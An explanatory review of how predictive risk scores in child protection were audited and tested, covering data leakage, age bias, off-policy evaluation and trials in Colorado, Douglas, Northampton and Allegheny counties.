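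The developers used about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe notification or began a preventive measure. Preventive measures could be as mild as practical help for the family. The final model had nine inputs, including age, recent notifications and past placements. It converted its predictions into scores from 1 to 10, with a tenth of predictions at each score.

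**Data leakage.** Leakage occurs when information from the test cases is used to build a model, which can make the test result too good. The developers rescaled every input using the average and spread of the whole dataset before splitting it into 70% for building and 30% for testing. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the model probably performs worse than reported, and cite research in which similar flaws changed the AUC by up to 0.35. They are right that the data should have been split first, but an effect near that size is unlikely here, because with 120,000 records, leaving out the test cases would hardly change an average. A more serious leak would occur if different notifications about the same child were in both the building and the test data.

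The auditors also object that the model predicts maltreatment from notifications about abuse, parental substance abuse and crimes by the child, while further notifications of these kinds count as maltreatment. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But past abuse can legitimately predict future abuse, provided the notification that prompted the score doesn't also count as the outcome. The stronger objection is that the maltreatment label combines very different events, including a crime by the child and help for the parents.

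**Inconsistent scores.** A placement in the past year slightly lowers a child's score, while one in the past five years raises it. This looks absurd, but the negative weight is tiny. A child placed last year also counts as placed in the past five years, so the combined effect is to raise the score. The auditors' invented children reveal a bigger problem:

| Invented child | Score |
|---|---|
| Aged 17, no notifications | 8 |
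| Aged 12, one notification, for example for skipping school | 7 |
| Newborn, one notification about parents' substance abuse | 6 |

The 17-year-old is an artificial example, because the tool scores only children whom someone has reported. The other two could easily appear in the same day's notifications, and few social workers would think the 12-year-old is in more danger.

The cause is the weight the model gives to age. In its formula, being four years older raises a child's predicted risk by about as much as one recent notification. Every child over 13 scores at least 6 on age alone. Hansen and colleagues found no research to justify such a large effect and call it age discrimination. They think it arose mainly because the authorities receive more notifications about older children, and because the data included no children without notifications.

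Age may still have predicted the label well. Teenagers are more likely than babies to commit crimes, for example, and a notification about a crime counted as maltreatment. If so, relying on age would have raised the model's score on an accuracy test against that label. An earlier version had an AUC of 0.75, which did not reveal the problem.

Two municipalities had already piloted the tool on 208 real cases between November 2018 and February 2019, without telling the families. Social workers rated each child's risk, saw the tool's score and could then change their rating, which they did in 21% of cases. One worker raised a 16-year-old's rating from 4 to 8 after seeing the tool's score of 10. Another rated a two-year-old 9 because of suspected neglect and kept that rating after seeing the tool's score of 1. The pilot showed that scores could influence staff, but not whether the changes improved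 the ratings. Testing the formula on invented children first would have revealed the age problem without involving any families.

### Estimating a new rule's results from past decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses past decisions to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. Staff sometimes made the decision the new rule would have made, and the method gives extra weight to these cases so that they also represent similar cases in which staff decided otherwise. In the notation used earlier, Xᵢ is the information about report i, Tᵢ is the decision staff made and Yᵢ is the outcome, 1 for harm and 0 for none. The new rule's decision is d(Xᵢ). The inverse-probability estimate of its value is

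V̂(d) = (1/n) × Σ [1{Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} / pᵢ] × Yᵢ

Here n is the number of reports, and 1{Tᵢ = d(Xᵢ)} is 1 if staff did what the rule would do and 0 if they didn't. The term pᵢ is the probability that staff would make the decision they actually made, given a report like this one. Because Y measures harm, a lower value is better.

Suppose a rule would have staff investigate families with a long history of reports and close the other cases. In the past, staff investigated half of the families with a long history and a third of the others.

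| Report | History | Staff | New rule | pᵢ | Yᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | Investigated | Investigate | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Long | Closed | Investigate | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Short | Investigated | Close | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Short | Closed | Close | 2/3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| E | Short | Closed | Close | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Report A has a weight of 2 and represents both families with a long history. Reports D and E have weights of 1.5 each and together represent the other three families. The contributions add up to 1.5, so the estimated rate of harm under the new rule is 1.5/5 = 30%, compared with 40% under the staff's decisions. Five cases are far too few for a real estimate, since the result would have been 70% if the child in report A had suffered harm.

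The method fails where staff never made the decision that the new rule would make. Suppose the agency also received five reports of sexual abuse, which the law required staff to investigate, and the new rule would close them all. None of the staff's decisions on these reports match the rule, so they add nothing to the sum, but n rises to ten. The estimate falls to 15%, as if closing the reports had made the children safe. Dividing by the total of the weights instead of n would bring it back to 30%, but that figure describes only the original five reports. The records don't show what happens when staff close a report of sexual abuse, and more records of the same kind won't help. An analyst can leave such reports out or make assumptions about them.

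The estimate depends on exchangeability, as counterfactual risk models do, and no test can confirm that exchangeability holds. Liu and colleagues describe methods that, instead of assuming it, calculate how much the estimate could change if caseworkers' unrecorded knowledge had a given amount of influence. The outcome must also be available for closed reports, which rules out using removal as the outcome but might allow injuries recorded by hospitals.

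Even a sound estimate applies only if staff always follow the rule. If the tool is advisory, the agency also needs evidence of how staff respond to it. Simulated cases can provide some of that evidence. The agency must also check that staff could carry out all the investigations the rule would require.

### A protocol with conditions for stopping

Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* recommends checking a model's performance, calibration, stability, differences between groups and usability, then running a pilot with safeguards. An agency should set the numerical limits for these checks before seeing any results, as the English researchers did, and let someone outside the development team decide whether the tool has passed.

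1. **Define the purpose.** Write down the decision, the outcome, the current method and the smallest improvement worth paying for. Involve staff and families, as *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers* advises English councils to do. Stop if the score doesn't address the decision staff have to make, or if there is no useful service to offer.
2. **Test on later local cases.** Leave a gap as long as the outcome takes to occur, and compare the model with a simple rule as well as current practice. Stop if it does no better than the simple rule, or if its errors exceed the agreed limit for any group.
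3. **Enter invented cases.** Ask experienced workers to rank them without seeing the scores. Stop if the model ranks a plainly endangered child below a safer one and nobody can justify the order.
4. **Run it silently.** Recalculate a random sample of live scores by hand, and test fairness again, since Amsterdam's correction for bias failed on live applications. Stop if scores arrive too late, if faults exceed the limit or if accuracy falls below the level set in step 2.
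5. **Try it with workers on closed cases.** Include wrong scores in a realistic proportion. Stop if the tool makes decisions worse overall, or if workers can't recognise dangerous errors.
6. **Estimate the effect on outcomes.** Use past decisions where they varied enough. Stop if plausible assumptions about unrecorded information suggest that the rule would increase harm. If staff never made the decisions the rule requires, treat its effect as unknown.
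7. **Plan a limited live trial.** Name a person who can switch the tool off, and agree which injuries, wrongful refusals or technical faults would require it. Don't start if the agency can't detect these events quickly enough to act.

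## Trials and natural experiments in working agencies

In a limited live trial, staff see the score for a randomly chosen group of families but not for the rest. Any later difference between the two groups comes from either the tool or chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. At least three American counties have run such trials in child protection. Other researchers have used natural experiments, in which an accident of timing or software gives a score to some staff and not to others.

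### Randomising families, teams or offices

Douglas County drew its screening teams at random each day. This design suits a study of the day's decisions, because every report has the same chance of reaching a team with the score. It suits long-term outcomes less well, because many families are reported again. Suppose half the teams have the score on any given day, and the hotline receives three reports about one family. If the first report goes to a team without the score, the chance that at least one of the next two goes to a team with it is still 75%. Most such families in the comparison group would then have had a report screened with the score, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

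Randomising households keeps a family in the same group however often people report it. But children move between relatives, so a child from one group may end up living with a child from the other. Staff also handle families from both groups, and habits they pick up from using the scores may change how they treat families without scores. Randomising whole offices would prevent that, but few counties have enough offices to even out the differences between them.

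Siblings live in the same home and are usually subject to the same decision, so two siblings provide less information than two unrelated children. If each household has m children whose outcomes correlate at ρ, a trial of n children provides about as much information as a trial of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated children. With two children per household and a correlation of 0.4, a trial of 4,681 children is equivalent to one of about 3,340 unrelated children.

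### Intention to treat

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of making a tool available, whether or not staff consult it. Researchers estimate it by comparing the whole group with the score to the whole group without it. Comparing only the cases in which staff looked at the score would be misleading, because staff may look more often when a report already worries them.

If the tool can make a difference only when staff consult it, researchers can also estimate the effect of consulting it:

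effect of consulting = intention-to-treat effect / share of cases in which staff consult the score

An agency deciding whether to buy the tool usually needs the intention-to-treat effect, since its own staff will ignore some scores too.

### Outside records and shared capacity

Hospital records are a better outcome for a trial than removals or new referrals, which depend partly on the agency's own decisions. But an investigator may send a child to a doctor about an old injury, so researchers may leave out records from the first few weeks after a report.

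The families in a trial also compete for the same investigators. Suppose an agency can investigate 60 of 200 families, and staff see scores for 100 of them. Without the tool, staff would investigate 30 families in each group. With it, they focus more on the families whose scores they can see, and investigate 35 of those and 25 of the others. If one investigation in five prevents a harm, the group with scores has one fewer harm than it would have had without the tool, and the other group has one more. When researchers compare the groups, the tool appears to prevent two harms per 100 families, but the agency has prevented no more harms overall. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether families without scores do worse on days when more of the other families have them.

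### The Colorado household trial

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a trial that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The paper's February 2026 version analyses 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning and sent about 30% of referrals for investigation. The model was trained on about 500,000 child-referrals from across the state and had an AUC of 0.76. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the household's history with child welfare.

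Software assigned each household, identified by the children's mother, to one of two groups the first time it appeared. In the meetings, someone read out the caller's account and then looked up the household. The screen showed scores for only one of the groups. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Workers didn't have to use the tool, but they wrote down the score in 73% of cases where it was available, and they may sometimes have looked at it without writing it down.

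The randomisation went wrong in places. The software overwrote the original assignment of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills left out. An attempted repair in March 2021 then caused another fault. The software began to assign siblings with no recorded mother one at a time, and moved all of them into the score group if any of them landed there. Three such siblings had a one in eight chance of being in the control group, when it should have been one in two. To correct for this, the researchers estimated

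Yᵢ = δ₀ + δ₁Aᵢ + γₛ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is child i's outcome, and Aᵢ is 1 if the score was available at the child's first report in the trial and 0 if not. The term γₛ adjusts for the number of siblings in the families affected by the fault, and εᵢ is everything else. The intention-to-treat effect is δ₁.

The main outcome was a "harm index" built from statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report. It averages six kinds of visit, each rescaled so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a rare kind of visit moves the index more than an ordinary emergency admission does. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046, meaning that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time). Dividing by 73%, the share of children whose scores the teams consulted, gives a fall of about 0.07 for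 those children.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

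All six fell, although none of the declines was statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. Children in the two groups were about equally likely to go to hospital for any reason, so the tool doesn't seem to have made families avoid doctors. For 11% of the children in the score group, teams tried to look up a score while the system was temporarily unavailable. These children did no better than the control group, which suggests the score itself made the difference.

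The trial found no clear change in re-referrals or removals. It was too small to support much of a conclusion about removals, since it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change.

### The same number of investigations, but different families

Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores. Grimon and Mills argue that these teams instead got better at telling which families needed a visit. Their main evidence comes from children whose first report the team closed. No investigation followed those reports, so any difference in what happened to the children should reflect which reports the teams chose to close. The harm index for closed reports was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, though this result is only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on a larger share of the children they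 visited, five percentage points above the control group's 6%, although they had not normally seen the score.

A score that sums up a family's past might free the team to think about the present, and the meeting notes give some support for this. Teams with the score were more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", by four percentage points each. Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or had uncertainty in the notes.

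It is harder to explain how such modest changes in conversation could have had so large an effect. If the score led teams to investigate an extra 5% of all the children, and to close reports on another 5% whom they would otherwise have investigated, each swap would have to reduce harm by a full standard deviation to produce an average fall of 0.05. Children whom the county removed during the trial had an index only 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. The effect is more plausible if there were many more swaps, or if a few of them involved children in extreme danger.

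The second possibility fits the data. Children in the top 1% of the index were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. They made up about 1.5% of the control group (roughly 31 of 2,098 children) and about 0.6% of the score group (roughly 16 of 2,583). Lowering the index by nine standard deviations for each of 15 children would be enough to lower the score group's average by 0.05 standard deviations.

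### How firm is the Colorado result?

A result that depends on so few children is fragile. When Grimon and Mills counted whether a child had each kind of visit, rather than how many, the index fell by 0.038 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Counting every harm-related visit once gave a fall of 13% (p = 0.10). The software fault also moved 80 children from the control group to the score group during the trial. If none of them had made any relevant hospital visits, the main effect would be 0.041 (p = 0.101).

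By August 2020, the researchers had registered the trial with the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments in advance. They had named the six hospital outcomes beforehand, but had not said how they would combine them or planned to look at the top 1%. Several other ways of combining the outcomes give similar results, which is reassuring, but the p-value of 0.046 is so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 that such choices could affect whether the result is statistically significant.

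The estimates have also changed between drafts. The January 2025 version of *Better Together?* reported a 29% fall in child injuries, compared with 21% now. An earlier draft suggested that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose reports went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool, and now exclude these children.

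The researchers looked for competition between the groups by checking whether children without scores did worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of it, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. The unchanged number of investigations is stronger evidence against competition, since the group with scores was not taking more than its share of them. That group could still have taken more of the investigators' time.

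The racial results need even more caution. Among children with below-average scores in the control group, Black children were about 43 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children. With the tool, this gap almost vanished, but the whole sample included only 170 Black children. The researchers' preregistered analysis, which uses the full 20-point score, also points to a narrower gap, but the result is not statistically significant.

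The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, which is cheap if the benefit is real. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million by preventing the maltreatment of 20 children, at $62,500 per child. The figure of 20 comes from the unplanned analysis of the top 1%, and some of these children may have been maltreated before the trial. A quarter of the estimated saving would still roughly cover the cost of the first two years.

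### Could the algorithm have decided alone?

State law prevented the county from letting the algorithm decide which families to investigate in a third group, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened. They ranked the control group by score and assumed that the county had investigated the top 30%, the same share that staff investigated.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
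|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the recorded harm | Assume that closing the report would have done no damage |
| Staff closed | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigating | Use the recorded harm |

The assumption in the top right corner favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably benefited from the visit. The benefit in the bottom left corner is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. Teams with the score did better than this best case for the algorithm if an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, and about equally well if it reduced harm by more, but the difference was never statistically significant. The abstract's statement that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation" is therefore too confident about harm.

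The evidence on who gets investigated is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about benefit. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated.

Another calculation tests a milder policy, which would require staff to investigate reports about children with the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports staff closed, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above average when staff could see the score. The rule might have helped teams without access to the score, but it would have added little for teams that could already see it. This estimate is also imprecise, because few children had both a score of 20 and a closed report.

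### Douglas County and Northampton County

*Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's designers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, describes a year-long trial that began in February 2019. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial and, according to Grimon and Mills, found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little data to measure whether the tool later helped or harmed children. The pandemic and the decision to randomise teams instead of households limited the data.

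The Northampton County trial in Pennsylvania gave a predictive risk score to the supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors could see the score alongside the usual records, children with the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services and to enter foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

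This is the clearest case of staff acting on high scores, but the fall in referrals is ambiguous. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher might have reported, so extra placements could reduce referrals even if the children were no happier or safer. A fall among children who received services and stayed at home would be better evidence. Foster care also has downsides for a child that a count of referrals doesn't measure.

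Jason Baron told StateScoop, a news site about state government technology, that predictive risk models do not use race as an input and have not increased racial disparities in foster care placement. Oregon's tool, however, did use race as an input.

### Mornings with the score, afternoons without

The large western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied launched its tool in December 2021. A limitation in its case management system meant that teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Nobody had chosen this arrangement to favour particular families, so it offered a natural experiment. The usual way to analyse one is a difference-in-differences calculation:

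effect = (morning rate after launch − morning rate before) − (afternoon rate after launch − afternoon rate before)

Subtracting the afternoon change removes the effect of anything that influenced both sessions, such as a new policy. The method assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of child-referrals and afternoon teams 37%, a gap of 11 points. If the gap was 15 points before the launch, the tool reduced the screen-in rate by four points, but if it was seven, the tool increased the rate by four. Haim and Vaithianathan can't tell which happened, because unreliable time stamps kept them from sorting earlier referrals into morning and afternoon. They describe a difference-in-differences design in their abstract, but write in their discussion of limitations that the time stamps made one impossible. They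 adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the details of each referral instead, but these adjustments can't show how large the gap was before the launch.

The data cover about 130,000 child-referrals, but the analysis of the tool's availability includes only about 22,800 of them, and the main analysis of its use only 6,845.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the tool affected low-risk referrals. The abstract reports that fewer of them were screened in and that the tool had no effect on higher-risk referrals. One passage in the results attributes the overall effect to an increase in low-risk referrals screened in, but a different calculation that follows shows a decrease. An appendix compares cases by whether the score was available, which is closer to an intention-to-treat analysis. With all adjustments, the screen-in rate fell by 3.7 percentage points for very-low-risk referrals,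 which is not statistically significant, and rose by about 4.8 points for high-risk ones.

The results for later referrals conflict as well. In one comparison, families were three percentage points less likely to be referred to the hotline again within two years if staff had used the tool, and in another they were five points more likely. Neither is a fair test, because both compare cases in which staff used the tool with cases in which they didn't.

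Haim and Vaithianathan also studied the colours on the screen, which ran from green to red. Referrals just either side of a colour boundary have almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in investigations at the boundary suggests that the colour influenced staff. Teams screened in more referrals and ordered more formal investigations just above the boundary between orange and red. At most of the other boundaries nothing changed, and at the lowest one the screening rate unexpectedly fell. With four boundaries and two outcomes to test, one or two of these results could be due to chance.

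The effects on decisions were small and faded after the first months, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. Staff may have learned what they could from the scores, or got used to looking at them and ignoring them. The model may also have become less accurate. In Colorado, harm fell by about the same amount for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial. The reduction disappeared for those who entered last, but their hospital records covered only a few months.

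### Before-and-after studies and comparisons of many counties

Allegheny's evidence comes from comparing decisions before and after the launch, which can't rule out other causes. In a journal paper published in July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps narrowed in case openings and removals as well as in screening, according to Haim and Vaithianathan. The narrower gap in removals is the more important result because removal affects a family far more than screening does.

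Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, of Stanford University, carried out Allegheny County's outside evaluations. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, and a closed report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months, a short time in which to discover neglect. In the second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), they also set out to measure longer-term referrals and removals. According to Grimon and Mills, the before-and-after evidence from Allegheny shows smaller racial disparities but less clear results for children's welfare.

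Haim and Vaithianathan summarise two studies of tools that staff used after they had screened a report in. Martin Eiermann's 2024 study of 121 counties found smaller gaps between racial groups but no clear reduction in repeat maltreatment assessments, and possibly more intervention in poor families. A 2022 study led by E. M. Parker found that some counties investigated more poor families after adopting a tool, while disparities shrank in other counties in the same state. Counties aren't chosen at random to adopt a tool, and those that adopt one may also be reforming their services in other ways.

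### Where designers took part in the evaluation

Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein helped design the Allegheny tool (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017, *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*). Both also co-wrote the Allegheny study with Rittenhouse, and Vaithianathan co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study. The Colorado trial has different authors, but Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool, ran the randomisation and supplied the scores, and the trial is part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. In Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues left the trial to independent evaluators.

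Designers' involvement in a study doesn't make its result wrong, and they know the data better than anyone. Haim and Vaithianathan reported that the effects faded, which is unfavourable to the tool. But they also conclude that it seems to allow more accurate and less noisy decisions, which is more than a study with small effects and no earlier comparison can support. The Colorado trial is better protected against choices that favour the tool, because its main outcome came from hospital records that the designers never had. Its main weakness is that the designers' centre also ran the software that misassigned some of the children.

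### Why similar models had different effects

| Setting and design | Who used the score | Accuracy | Change in decisions | Change in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Colorado county, randomised households | Screening teams, before deliberating | AUC 0.76 | Same number of investigations, apparently better aimed | Harm index down 0.05 standard deviations, injury admissions down 21% |
| Douglas County, randomised team-days | Screening teams, usually after discussion | 35% of children scoring 20 later removed | Slightly shorter discussions, some change in investigations | Too little data to tell |
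| Northampton County, randomised trial | Supervisors choosing cases for closer scrutiny | – | More services and placements at the highest scores | Fewer later referrals |
| Large western county, mornings and afternoons | Screening teams, mornings only | AUC 0.76 | Small shifts that faded | Conflicting results for later referrals |
| Allegheny County, before and after | Call screeners and supervisors | AUC 0.70 for the first version | Smaller racial gaps in screening and case openings | Smaller racial gap in removals, effect on welfare unclear |
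| 121 counties, aggregate comparison | Staff handling screened-in reports | – | Smaller racial gaps, possibly more intervention in poor families | No clear fall in repeat maltreatment assessments |

The Colorado county and the western county make the most useful comparison. Both used the score in team meetings about new reports, both models had an AUC of 0.76, and workers consulted them about equally often. After the launch in the western county, staff used the tool for 4,424 of the 5,864 child-referrals that went to morning sessions (about 75%), compared with at least 73% in Colorado. Accuracy and uptake therefore don't explain why one study found a substantial benefit and the other found little.

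The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Haim and Vaithianathan looked mainly at how many referrals teams screened in at each level of risk. The Colorado tool also had almost no effect on that measure. Its apparent benefit came from better choices among families with similar scores, and researchers saw it only when they linked the children to hospital records. The western county's tool might have had the same benefit without anyone noticing. It's also possible that neither tool helped and the Colorado result was due to chance.

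When teams see the score may also matter. Colorado's teams looked it up after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so a surprising score could change what they discussed. Douglas County's teams usually looked it up only after their discussion. The models in Douglas County and the western county were probably very similar, since their developers report the same number of child-referrals in the training data (221,519) and the same number of inputs (460).

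In Northampton County, supervisors saw the score when deciding how closely to watch a case, whereas in Colorado hotline teams saw it when deciding whether to investigate. Hotline teams are bound by the legal test for an investigation, while supervisors have more freedom to take a family's history into account. This could explain why high scores led to more services and placements in Northampton County but did not lead to more investigations in Colorado.

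An AUC also doesn't measure how much a score adds to what staff already know. Colorado's workers could look up nearly everything the model used, so the tool mostly saved them the work of compiling it. That would help a hurried team with a complicated family more than a team with time to read the file. A county could cheaply test how much timing matters by giving every team the score and randomising whether they see it before or after discussing the report.
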